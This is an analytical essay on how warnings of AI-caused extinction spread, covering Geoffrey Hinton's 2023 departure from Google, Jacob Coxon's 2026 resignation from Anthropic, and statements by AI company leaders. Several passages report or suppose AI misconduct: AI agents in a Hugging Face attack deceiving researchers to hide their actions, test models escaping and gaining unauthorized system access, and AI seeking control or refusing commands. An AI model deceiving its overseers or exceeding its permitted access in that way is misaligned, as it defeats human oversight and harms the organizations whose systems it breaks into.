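Hinton, who was 75, had spent most of his career on neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strength of many simple connections. SiliconANGLE's *Deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, warns of AI risks* (2023) credits him with popularizing backpropagation, which trains a network by working backward from an error to the connections that caused it. In 2012 he and two students at the University of Toronto built a network that greatly improved image recognition, and Google bought his company. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. His former student Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist at OpenAI.

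Joshua Rothman, who profiled Hinton for the *New Yorker*, gave another reason to listen to him in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*. Hinton had kept working on neural networks when hardly anyone thought they would succeed, and he had been proved right. Some of the press also embellished his biography. Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, an interview for the *Spectator*, wrongly called Hinton a grandson of the logician George Boole, who died in 1864.

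A source's prestige helps its message get past the filters in an amplification station. Kasperson and colleagues suggested that a warning from an independent scientist or a group of Nobel laureates may well command attention and belief, while a press release from the nuclear industry has to overcome doubts about the industry's motives. When Hinton resigned, he went from being a Google vice president to being an independent scientist. He understood that this made him more credible, though he said so about his praise for Google. He told Lazarus that he wanted to say good things about the company, and "it's much more credible if I'm not there".

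### His reasons, and a correction

Hinton called his reasons for leaving "complicated". He told Lazarus that, at his age, he was finding it harder to remember the fine details that technical work requires. He wanted to tell the public how responsible Google had been. He also thought that people who work for an organization inevitably censor themselves, even if nobody tells them what to say. In the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, he said, "I'm 75, so it's time to retire."

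Hinton objected to how the *Times* article, by Cade Metz, presented his departure. In a Twitter post the same day, which Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023) reproduces, he wrote that Metz "implies that I left Google so that I could criticize Google". He said he had actually left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and added that the company had acted very responsibly. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) included the correction, and Inquirer Technology's *Google AI pioneer says he quit to speak freely about technology’s ‘dangers’* (2023) put his stated reason in the headline.

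Hinton's fear of extinction was fairly new. In a 2021 commencement address that the Daily Times quotes, he said autonomous weapons terrified him much more than robots taking over, which he thought was "a very long way off". He told Lazarus that Google's language model PaLM had shocked him by explaining why a joke was funny. He had also come to think that digital minds had an advantage over brains. Thousands of copies of one model can each learn something different and share it at once, whereas people teach one another slowly.

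Hinton described a danger that begins when people give an AI system a goal and let it set sub-goals, which makes it more efficient. He argued that because control helps with almost any goal, the system would soon try to get more of it. He compared this to a baby in a highchair who keeps dropping a spoon to make his mother pick it up. If several such systems competed, he said, the one that made the most copies of itself would win, and he saw no reason to think that being nice to humans would help it do so. He said "we don't know the answer" to whether a household robot much smarter than its owner would keep following orders.

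Hinton had said much of this publicly before he resigned. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* recalls that in a March 2023 interview, while he still worked at Google, he said it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity. By May he was telling Lazarus that there was "a significant chance". His wording was stronger, but the more obvious difference was that he had now left his job to say it.

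### What the headlines kept and added

Most of the headlines used the word "Godfather", a good example of what Kasperson and colleagues mean by a symbol. It presents Hinton's retirement as a family drama, with AI as the godchild he is warning the world about. It also makes him sound unique, although the BBC article calls Bengio "another so-called godfather", and Bengio had already signed the pause letter in March. A few headlines left the nickname out. SiliconANGLE used "deep learning pioneer", and *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology's 'dangers'*, a CNN report carried by KERO, used "godfather" only in the text.

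Several outlets reported Hinton's mixed feelings about his work as plain regret. According to *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*, an article in an AI newsletter, the *Times* had reported that part of him regretted his life's work. The newsletter's headline left out "part of him". The BBC reported that he "now regretted his work". JOE (2023), a British website, said he regretted his life's work, and Fortune (2023) put that in its headline. Yet when Lazarus asked him about it that week, he answered, "I don't really have regrets." He thought working on AI might have turned out to be unfortunate but had been "a wise decision at the time". U of T News' *Humanity is at a 'turning point' with AI* (2023) reported that he said much the same on television in October. The reporters did have some grounds for hearing regret, because he told both the *Times* and the *Spectator* that somebody else would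 have done the work if he hadn't, and both times he called this an excuse.

Coverage of Hinton's departure often mentioned extinction last. *The Guardian*'s report, which survives in a copy titled *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton quits Google*, mentioned misinformation in its headline and then listed misinformation, lost jobs and "existential risk", in that order. Neowin's article also went from fake images in the near future to the end of humanity "down the road". Editors who listed the nearest danger first made the largest one look like an afterthought, which weakened the extinction claim. The University of Oxford's alumni article *WE MIGHT BE DOOMED, BUT IT’S NOT A NEW IDEA* gives a longer list of the dangers Hinton sees, but puts the threat from superintelligence above them all.

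Other editors also amplified Hinton's warning. *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology’s ‘dangers’* (Korn, 2023) had a mild headline, but CNN placed a video on the same page whose title said that AI could kill humans and there might be no way to stop it. *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton describes ‘nightmare scenario’ as he quits Google* (McShane, 2023) took the phrase "nightmare scenario" from Hinton's answer to the BBC about what might happen if someone like Vladimir Putin let robots set their own sub-goals. Hinton had introduced it as "just a kind of worst-case scenario", but the headline left that out.

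SCMP's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton quits Google to warn the world*, which the agency AFP supplied, wrongly quotes Hinton as telling the *Times* that advances in AI posed "profound risks to society and humanity". The phrase comes from the pause letter, as Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* makes clear. Hinton told Lazarus there was no chance "whatsoever" of a pause, the letter's main demand, because China would not join one, and he told the BBC that development should not stop. Readers of the AFP report would probably have thought he supported the letter.

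### What a resignation signals

Nobody was hurt when Hinton left Google, so the event mattered only for its signal value, meaning what it seemed to reveal. Kasperson and colleagues explain in a 1988 paper that a train wreck may kill many people but cause little alarm elsewhere, because everyone understands trains, while a small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory frightens people because it suggests that worse will follow. A table in the paper lists five events with potentially high signal value and the message people may take from each. One is the resignation of regulators or corporate officials "in 'conscience'", for which the message is "The managers are concealing the risks: they cannot be trusted".

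That fits Hinton badly, because he said the opposite about his managers. Two other rows of the table fit him better. Kasperson and colleagues paired a report that industrial gases are depleting the ozone layer with the message that a new and possibly catastrophic risk has emerged. They paired news of waste leaking from a hazardous site with the message that the risk managers are not in control. Hinton's account of Google suggested both messages. He said the company had responsibly kept its chatbots to itself for years until Microsoft and OpenAI released theirs, and then "There was no choice". Well-meaning managers who cannot stop are arguably more worrying than dishonest ones, since replacing them would not help.

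Still, Hinton gave people some reason to suspect concealment. Smithsonian Magazine reports that he told CNN he wanted to "blow the whistle", and a whistleblower normally exposes a secret. His remark about self-censorship also applied to everyone who still worked at an AI company. If even Hinton had held back, a reader could reasonably wonder what less famous employees were not saying. So people could infer that the public wasn't hearing everything, even if no manager had hidden anything. It is unknown how many people did infer this, and the 1988 table lists plausible readings without data on how often people adopt them.

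### A number with several meanings

Hinton's estimate of the risk later became as well known as his resignation, but in May 2023 he told Lazarus, "I don't want to give a number." When Lazarus pressed him, he said, in what he called a very sloppy summary of Pascal, that if there are two alternatives and you understand very little, you should say 50 percent. Philosophers call this the principle of indifference. Its weakness is that the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Someone who lists extinction, survival under the rule of machines and survival in charge of them would, by the same reasoning, put the chance of extinction at one third.

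In a 2024 video, Hinton explained how he got to the lower figure that most people quote. He said he actually thought the risk was above 50 percent, but didn't say so because other people thought it was lower. Taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew, he considered 10 to 20 percent plausible.

In October 2024 Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics for early work on neural networks. The prize was unrelated to forecasting, but reporters could now present his warning as a Nobel laureate's. That December a BBC radio program asked whether he still put the chance of an AI apocalypse at one in ten. *AI vs hoomans🍌* (2024), a blog post that reproduces a newspaper report of the exchange, quotes his answer as "Not really, 10% to 20%". When the guest editor, the former chancellor Sajid Javid, remarked that his estimate was going up, Hinton replied, "If anything." The exchange led to the Irish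 Examiner headline *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity*. But the two figures described different events. The article gives the older 10 percent as the chance of "a catastrophic outcome" and the new range as the chance of extinction within three decades.

The event and the deadline in Hinton's reported estimates have kept changing. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, a summary of one of his talks, gives a 20 percent chance of catastrophe within 20 years. NewsTomato's *젠슨 황, 노벨상 석학 힌턴에 “AI종말론 그만하라…무책임* (2026), a Korean news report, says he put the chance of social collapse at about 10 percent, then a few paragraphs later says he put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 percent. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, moves the estimate back to Hinton's departure from Google, although Hinton had declined to give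 Lazarus a number that week. When Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, asked him in November 2026 whether AI might exterminate mankind, Hinton gave no figure but said he thought there was "a significant chance", the same words he had used to Lazarus three and a half years before.

### Does building neural networks make someone a good forecaster?

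Kennedy asks why you wouldn't listen to a man who has devoted his life to understanding how AI works. Hinton also seems to have had little to gain, since he was retired and casting doubt on his own achievement.

In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called Hinton's talk irresponsible, according to NewsTomato. He said that the 10 percent figure was not based on science and did not become science because a scientist had said it. Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, quotes him as saying that such forecasts "are hurtful". Huang sells the chips that AI companies train their models on, so he has an obvious interest in keeping people calm about AI. But he is right that knowing how to build something is different from knowing what will happen once other people have it.

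He also said that Hinton's predictions had all failed. That is wrong about the most important one, because Hinton bet his career on neural networks and they worked. But Hinton's record on timing is poor. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within about five years, and hospitals are still training them. Then he erred in the other direction. Until shortly before he left Google, he thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and he changed his mind because the systems improved much faster than he had expected.

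Hinton's expertise covers some parts of his argument better than others. He is as qualified as anyone to say that copies of a network can pool what they learn, or that systems with goals will form sub-goals. He has no special knowledge of whether governments will cooperate or whether a superintelligence would find people in its way. He told the BBC that he was an expert on the science, not on policy. Even on the science, his prestige is limited evidence, because LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, rejects the warning. Hinton's credentials, like the signatures on the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, are a reason to pay attention to the extinction claim, but they don't establish how large the risk is.

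Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent is also not independent of other researchers' opinions, since he reached it by deferring to them. If some of them raised their own estimates because Hinton was worried, they would be influencing each other, much like the neighbors in Kuran and Sunstein's account of the waste dump, and their agreement would be weaker evidence than it looked.

Huang's objection also weakens his own position. Nobody has a good record at forecasting human extinction, because there are no past cases to learn from, and saying the chance is too small to discuss is also a forecast. Hinton, meanwhile, no longer has only his authority to offer. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), he points to a July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which AI agents instructed to exploit a software flaw worked together and deceived the human researchers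 to hide what they had done. The attack was far short of extinction, but people can examine it for themselves.

### Expert first, campaigner later

In May 2023 Hinton was mainly an expert source whom others made prominent, though he helped them. Lazarus arrived for an interview ten minutes after the *Times* published its story, so Hinton had evidently arranged to talk to several reporters around the announcement, and two days later he told a conference, "I'm sounding the alarm". But an availability entrepreneur has an agenda, and Hinton told the same conference that he wished he had "a nice, simple solution" to push but didn't. He praised the company he had just left and told the BBC that AI would do more good than harm in the short term. He also corrected a newspaper account that made his exit sound more dramatic than it was, which someone trying to start a cascade would have had good reason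 to let stand.

Hinton took on an agenda gradually. He signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that same month and the call for a prohibition on superintelligence in 2025. By October 2025, *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2025) was describing his work since leaving Google as "a campaign" to convince governments, corporations and citizens. In 2023 he had told Lazarus that the only case he knew of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother. He later turned that example into a proposal. *Godfather of AI Proposes Maternal Programming Amid Dire Warnings for Humanity* (Shein, 2025) reports that he wanted developers to build something like a mother's instincts into AI.

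Ma reports that by September 2026, when Hinton briefed US senators, he gave Congress perhaps one year to act and wanted independent evaluators to test AI models for the government. He said regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. He had also noticed that a comparison with how the Food and Drug Administration checks medicines worked on the senators. He fits Kuran and Sunstein's definition because he pressed for a law, set a deadline and kept track of which comparisons persuaded people.

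Hinton is unusual, however, in that he generally gives a figure for the risk well below the one he believes, and he keeps adding complications that a campaigner might cut. When he told the *Atlantic* that an AI ordered to reduce carbon dioxide might decide to get rid of people, he added that a really smart one would realize this was not what anyone had meant. He also does not control how others use his name. When a much younger researcher resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill all humans within ten years, Pakistan's The News International put Hinton in the headline of its article, *Geoffrey Hinton's AI warning* (2026).

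## Why did Jacob Coxon's resignation spread further than earlier ones?

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Less than two days later, Forlini (2026) reported that the post had over 150 million views. Geoffrey Hinton, who had a far greater reputation, gave a similar warning after leaving Google in 2023. Two other researchers, Jan Leike and Mrinank Sharma, had since left frontier AI companies with warnings, and neither had a tenth of Coxon's audience. The most likely reasons for the difference are that AI agents had broken into other organizations' computers that summer and that Coxon's colleagues said within hours that he was right, though luck probably explains much of the rest.

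### Three departures

Leike co-led OpenAI's "superalignment" project, which was meant to find ways to control AI much smarter than people. He resigned in May 2024, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic later that month. Sharma worked on Anthropic's safeguards team and left in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril".

Coxon was less senior than Leike. The *Wall Street Journal* story on his resignation, which the Greek outlet To Vima republished, describes him as a Briton who studied mathematics and specialized in pretraining, the stage when a model learns from vast amounts of data. According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, he joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on GPT-4o, one of its best-known models. He had been at Anthropic for only four months.

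| | Leike | Sharma | Coxon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | OpenAI, May 2024 | Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
| Work | Controlling superintelligence | Safeguards | Pretraining |
| Complaint | Products came before safety | "The world is in peril" | Companies are racing and "gambling with our lives" |
| Views on X | 6.1 million | About 1 million in 48 hours | Over 150 million in under 48 hours |

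Lichtenberg, who compared the three in *Fortune*, calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's. Both posts had the same target, but Leike's best-known sentence is about one company's priorities, so a reader could see it as part of an office dispute. Sharma's phrase is more alarming but doesn't specify the danger, and the *Journal* reported that Sharma left to study poetry.

Coxon was much blunter. In the third of his seven posts he wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." He said executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but admit their fear in private. By his account, many at OpenAI carried on because they had not absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it but thought they had to get there first because nobody else would act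 responsibly. He thought no private company should take such a gamble. He was hopeful that American companies could agree to slow down, but thought preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Coxon's thread barely explains how AI would kill anyone and mostly reports what other people believe. That made it easier to confirm than Hinton's argument about sub-goals, since a colleague needed only to say "yes, we do think that". Kasperson and colleagues wrote in 1988 that resignations on grounds of conscience can send the message that managers are concealing the risks, and the thread fits that message. Hinton had praised his managers, whereas Coxon said that what his managers told the public differed from what they said in private.

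Gizmodo notes that Coxon acknowledged he was revealing no secrets about what industry leaders believe. He told *Time* that the word "doomer" was "kind of insane", since the companies' chief executives had voiced the same fears in public. Mills (2026) calls him a whistleblower in the Axios article *Scoop*, but he told her that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead. He was worried about what the pressure to race would lead the company to do later.

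### What 150 million views means

X adds to a post's view count when a signed-in user sees it, whether in the main feed, in search results or on the author's profile. The user doesn't have to follow the author, open the thread or read the whole post. Someone who sees the post on a phone and again on a laptop can count twice. If the average viewer saw Coxon's post three times, 150 million views would come from 50 million people.

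News reports tended not to distinguish between seeing Coxon's posts and agreeing with them. The Associated Press story *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) said that his posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. Lichtenberg went further, writing that "over 100 million accounts on X" were telling us that it had become acceptable to discuss an AI apocalypse. Some of those accounts belonged to people who thought Coxon was ridiculous, and many more must have belonged to people who scrolled past.

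X also counts views of each post in a thread separately. Coxon's first post, presumably the one with the widely quoted view count, mentions racing, superintelligence and gambling with lives, but the sentence about killing everyone comes two posts later. Many viewers may therefore have seen the extinction claim only in someone else's summary, or not at all. But the count leaves out everyone who learned of the resignation from a newspaper, a screenshot or a friend.

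The three view counts are not quite comparable. Sharma's covers 48 hours, while *Fortune* reported Leike's more than two years after he posted, so his had far longer to grow. Coxon's lead is therefore somewhat larger than it looks. X's ranking software and users have also changed since 2024, and nobody outside the company can say how many views Leike's post would get today.

X's records of why it showed Coxon's post to each user would settle how it spread. Repost counts are weaker evidence, and *Fortune* published one only for Sharma's post, which had about 5,000 reposts for 1 million views, or one for every 200. At that rate, Coxon's would have had about 750,000 by the time it reached 150 million views. A much lower number would suggest that X's software had shown the post to people who followed neither Coxon nor anyone who shared it. But the ratio would be ambiguous even with counts for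 all three posts. When a post spreads beyond its usual audience, it is shown to many people who don't care about the subject, so a smaller share of viewers repost it whatever the software does.

### The first week

- Sunday, September 6: OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a blog post that called for "extreme caution" and a coordinated slowdown.
- Tuesday, September 8: The *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive on Coxon's departure. He posted his thread that evening, Pacific time.
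- Overnight: Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct. The count reached nearly 76 million, according to ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, an article on a marketing site that credits its figures to Deadline and Axios.
- Wednesday, September 9: Coxon told Axios that he had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested. Somebody created a Wikipedia article about him. The count passed 115 million.
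- Thursday, September 10: The trade press was summarizing an interview he had given to *Wired*, as Gonzales (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, did. The count passed 150 million.
- Sunday, September 13: The count stood at 169 million, 28 times Leike's, according to the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*. By then Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

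Nearly half of that week's views came on the first night, before most newspapers had published anything. The later coverage prolonged the story, partly because the view count had become news. Forlini mentioned the 150 million views near the top of her article, and Lichtenberg devoted a whole article to why the post had spread. Readers who had never heard of Coxon now had a reason to look him up, and those who did so on X could add to the view count.

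Coxon's warning was about systems that companies have not built yet. He told the *Journal* that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already", and that once AI systems could improve themselves, they might advance far enough to refuse commands. But "gambling with our lives" is in the present tense, and someone who saw only the first post could easily have thought he meant the chatbot on their phone.

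### "Jacob is correct"

Reporters covering Coxon's resignation could also quote Hubinger's reply, and neither Leike's departure nor Sharma's had given them anything like it. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Hubinger as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that he put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was "not clearly on track to". Solving alignment here means finding a way to make such a system reliably do what people want.

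Two more Anthropic safety researchers agreed. Lichtenberg reports that Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Samuel Marks, who leads a team on overseeing models, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Marks said he was speaking only for himself.

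Companies usually contradict people who leave with accusations, or say that they lacked the full picture. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes Anthropic's spokesperson as saying that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. The spokesperson did not deny anything Coxon had said about his colleagues' beliefs, and it was surprising that Coxon and the colleagues who stayed agreed.

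Hubinger's agreement also came early enough to affect the spread. Stanciuc's article, which already quotes him, is timestamped 7:33 a.m. GMT on September 9, or 12:33 a.m. in San Francisco. Hubinger must have replied within a few hours of the thread, while the count was rising fastest.

Hubinger didn't confirm Coxon's deadline, though. Coxon's was the end of the decade, about four years away, while Hubinger's "next decade" most naturally means the ten years to 2036. paddo shortened this to "this decade", which brings the deadline forward by about six years and makes the two men agree more closely than they did. Stanciuc quoted Hubinger accurately, but then paraphrased "not clearly on track" as not being on a path to a plan at all. Nolan compared Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that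 AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when asked specifically about humans losing control. The survey set no ten-year deadline, so a similar figure from Hubinger is a much more alarming forecast.

The three colleagues are not independent witnesses, because they work at the same company, read the same internal documents and presumably talk about this every week. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, says many employees of the leading companies share Coxon's views, though he isn't sure that most do. He also describes people at these companies, especially Anthropic, as out of touch and working with a "religious energy" that is bound to distort their judgment. Lambert is not a neutral observer, since he considers the chance of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing, but his point is fair. It resembles Kuran and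 Sunstein's remark about the anti-nuclear activist whose friends are all anti-nuclear activists. The colleagues' agreement is good evidence for Coxon's claim about what people at Anthropic believe, but much weaker evidence that the belief is true.

### Machines that broke out

When *Wired* asked Coxon why his warning had drawn wide attention when so many similar ones had not, he said it was "basically a question of timing" and pointed to the summer's incidents.

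Huamani reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed within about a week of each other that models they were testing had escaped and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Hugging Face was among the victims. Marks stressed that nobody had asked the models to do this. Both companies paused some of their tests while they added monitoring and safeguards. The harm was modest, but the incidents were a strong warning that worse could follow.

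In 2024, people who judged the risk of AI escaping human control by what came to mind had only films to draw on. By September 2026 they had a recent news story involving named companies, the Hugging Face attack. Tversky and Kahneman thought people use stories to judge unprecedented events, and the attack supplied the beginning of one. Coxon himself called it a warning shot. Lambert compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which the incidents and a run of AI breakthroughs in mathematics had since dried out.

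Timing fits well with Coxon's resignation spreading further than Leike's and Sharma's, since both of them left before the incidents. It fits less well with the response to an open letter that employees of frontier AI companies signed in July, after the Hugging Face attack. The letter asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg counts more than 1,100 signers and Nolan more than 1,300, including Pachocki, founders of Anthropic and, according to the *Journal*, Coxon. The letter had far more authority behind it than Coxon's thread and came when the incidents were fresher, yet Lichtenberg found that it had nothing like the same effect. Pachocki's own warning came two days before Coxon's and appeared mostly as background in the coverage of Coxon.

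Coxon was almost invisible as one of a thousand names on the letter but became famous when he quit that same summer, though his opinion was much the same. This suggests that the form of the message made the difference. The letter's signers wanted the option of slowing down, and said so in dry, official language. Coxon gave readers a story in which a young man walks out of his job, a race is the villain, and everyone might die. Kasperson and colleagues would call this dramatization, while Lambert says more bluntly that "fear sells".

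### Anger about data centers

Lichtenberg favors the explanation that Coxon's warning reached an American public that had already turned against the AI industry for other reasons. Companies were building enormous data centers to train and run their models, and nearby residents objected to the noise, the land use and the effect on electricity bills. In three opinion trackers, the turn against data centers came in February and March 2026. By September, 64 percent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey did not think building them rapidly was a good thing, and 77 percent were worried about higher electricity rates. In both Gallup and Economist/YouGov polls, at least 71 percent opposed a data center in their own area, more than opposed a nuclear plant. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of the year. Over the summer, the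 governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction.

On this account, there was no public anger at AI companies when Hinton resigned in 2023, hardly any when Leike resigned in 2024, and it was just appearing when Sharma resigned. This fits Kuran and Sunstein's point about what an audience is already prepared to believe. Someone who resents an AI company over their electricity bill may be quicker to share the news that one of its researchers thinks it is reckless.

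But the link between hostility to data centers and the spread of Coxon's thread is a guess. The thread doesn't mention data centers, electricity or jobs. The polls are American, whereas X has users all over the world, and nobody has shown that opponents of data centers shared his post more than other people did. Over the same months that hostility to data centers grew, AI models also became more powerful, the number of incidents rose, and the press became more interested in Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. We cannot separate the effects of these changes by comparing only three resignations, though the incidents at least are directly connected to what Coxon said.

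### Chance, and whether this was a cascade

Lichtenberg also offers "a less comfortable explanation", the availability cascade. Since a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, he says, the size of Coxon's audience doesn't make his claim any more credible than Sharma's or Hinton's. He adds that research has found arbitrary events often start cascades. One post may get enough attention to spread because of the hour, or because a particular large account happened to share it first, while an equally good earlier post does not.

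A little arithmetic shows how much luck can matter. Suppose that every 100 views of a post lead, through sharing, to another 90. Those 90 lead to 81 more, and so on, until the total is ten times the original audience. If every 100 views lead to another 99, the total is a hundred times the original audience:

total views = first audience ÷ (1 − further views per view).

Suppose two posts each start with an audience of 1 million, and people are a tenth more likely to pass on the second. The first could end with 10 million views and the second with 100 million. Sharing on X is much messier than this, but the example shows that Coxon's 28-fold lead over Leike needn't have a cause 28 times as strong. The incidents, Hubinger's reply and a few well-placed shares may each have added a little to the chance that a viewer would pass the post on. Gizmodo's writers were "gobsmacked" by the reaction to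 what they considered old news, and noticed that the singer Sheryl Crow was among those it frightened.

It is harder to tell whether this was an availability cascade in Kuran and Sunstein's sense. Their theory is about beliefs, and a view only means that the post appeared on a screen. To establish a cascade, someone would have to find people who came to believe in the danger, or began to say they did, because others were saying so. The post did have the conditions for one, since its view count was huge and public, famous people reacted to it, and most viewers could not check its claim. Hubinger, at least, is not evidence of a cascade, because he already had the fear he was reporting.

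### What Coxon arranged, and what others allege

Some of the publicity was planned. Coxon gave the *Wall Street Journal* an exclusive interview before he posted. Such deals are common, and they guarantee the source a prominent article and the newspaper a head start. The deal helps explain why a serious newspaper was covering the story from the first hour. It can't explain how far the story spread, because many exclusives about resignations get little attention.

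Lambert also thinks Coxon probably told AI safety groups about his plan in group chats, perhaps that morning, and asked them to share the thread. He offers no evidence for this and considers it normal practice. He notes that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his own warnings about AI, appeared on Joe Rogan's very popular podcast the same day. Lambert concludes that the episode looked like a well-executed media campaign but was "opportunistic media coordination", and that nobody involved, including Coxon, knew how far it would spread.

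The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who has spent much of his career trying to build human-level AI, takes a harsher view. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) argues that Coxon already believed AI was dangerous when he joined the companies, rather than becoming frightened by his work as a programmer. He also thinks Coxon timed his resignation with help from effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good and has long taken extinction from AI seriously. Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fear seems sincere. If Goertzel is right about this history, the popular version of the story needs correcting, but that doesn't show that Coxon deceived anyone. People who think a technology is dangerous often work on it in the hope of making it safer, and Coxon told the *Journal* that he had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation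 for safety.

The most specific allegation appeared on September 24 in Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026), a post summarizing the technology publication's own report. Citing unnamed sources, Pirate Wires said that DEY., a public relations firm with many prominent AI safety advocates as clients, was booking Coxon's interviews. One source, described as having direct knowledge, said the firm had also booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to overlap with Coxon's announcement. Pirate Wires also reported that Coxon had insisted he was not working with any outside organization. The summary does not include a reply from the firm.

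If DEY. began booking Coxon's interviews after his thread spread, its work did not cause the spread, and his denial may have been true when he made it. He might well have accepted help from a firm that his friends recommended, since people who become famous overnight get more requests than they can answer. The claim about Soares is more serious because it would mean that the firm knew the date beforehand and planned around it, but that claim rests on one anonymous person. Pirate Wires also has a side in the argument, since the same post refers to "the panic stirred up by Jacob".

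Even if that account is entirely accurate, a firm booking interviews does not explain 76 million views in one night. Campaigners had used similar methods before, including for Soares's book, with much less effect.

Coxon's finances are relevant to his motives, though they explain little about why people shared the post. He told Mills that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", because employees must stay six months before their first shares vest and he had left after four. This answers the most obvious suspicion, that he made Anthropic's product sound powerful to raise the value of his own shares in the company. However, he still holds shares in OpenAI, which might gain value if investors heard only that AI is powerful, and lose it if governments imposed the ban he thinks may be necessary. He may also benefit from the attention, since he told *Wired* that he might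 go into independent commentary on AI and he now has an audience for it.

On the undisputed facts, Coxon was a minor availability entrepreneur. He wanted other researchers to demand different conditions and perhaps a halt to more capable models, he arranged for a national newspaper to carry his message, and he answered the charge of marketing before anyone could make it. But a ruthless publicist would have chosen a different time. Anthropic was then reportedly planning to sell shares as early as mid-October, when a resignation would have embarrassed the company more. If Coxon had waited until November, he would also have kept his first Anthropic shares.

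## Did AI company leaders promote the extinction claim, and why?

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the extinction claim by signing the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement in May 2023. Altman had already made the claim before OpenAI existed. But none of them has promoted it consistently. In most years they talked more about misuse, concentrated power or the good that AI would do, and what they stressed changed with the audience. Their motives are hard to prove, though some explanations fit the record better than others.

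### What Altman said, and to whom

In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, Altman wrote in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In a follow-up, he asked governments to regulate it. In a May email to Elon Musk, later made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he wrote that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Around that time, he joked in public that AI would probably end the world but there would be great companies in the meantime.

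Altman was still blunt in January 2023, weeks after the launch of ChatGPT, when he told an interviewer that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". He was vaguer in front of Congress. At a Senate hearing on May 16, 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal read Altman his own 2015 sentence about the threat to humanity, and suggested that he may have been thinking of jobs. Altman talked about jobs in his reply. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who was also testifying, pointed out that Altman had not told the senators his worst fear. Altman then said he most feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". His written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* has headings on privacy, children's safety, disinformation, cybersecurity and the economy, but none on extinction.

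Altman also asked the senators for an agency to license the most powerful models. Six days later he, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, in which they asked for strong public oversight of the most powerful systems. The week after that, he joined scientists in signing the statement on extinction, a word he had avoided before the senators two weeks earlier.

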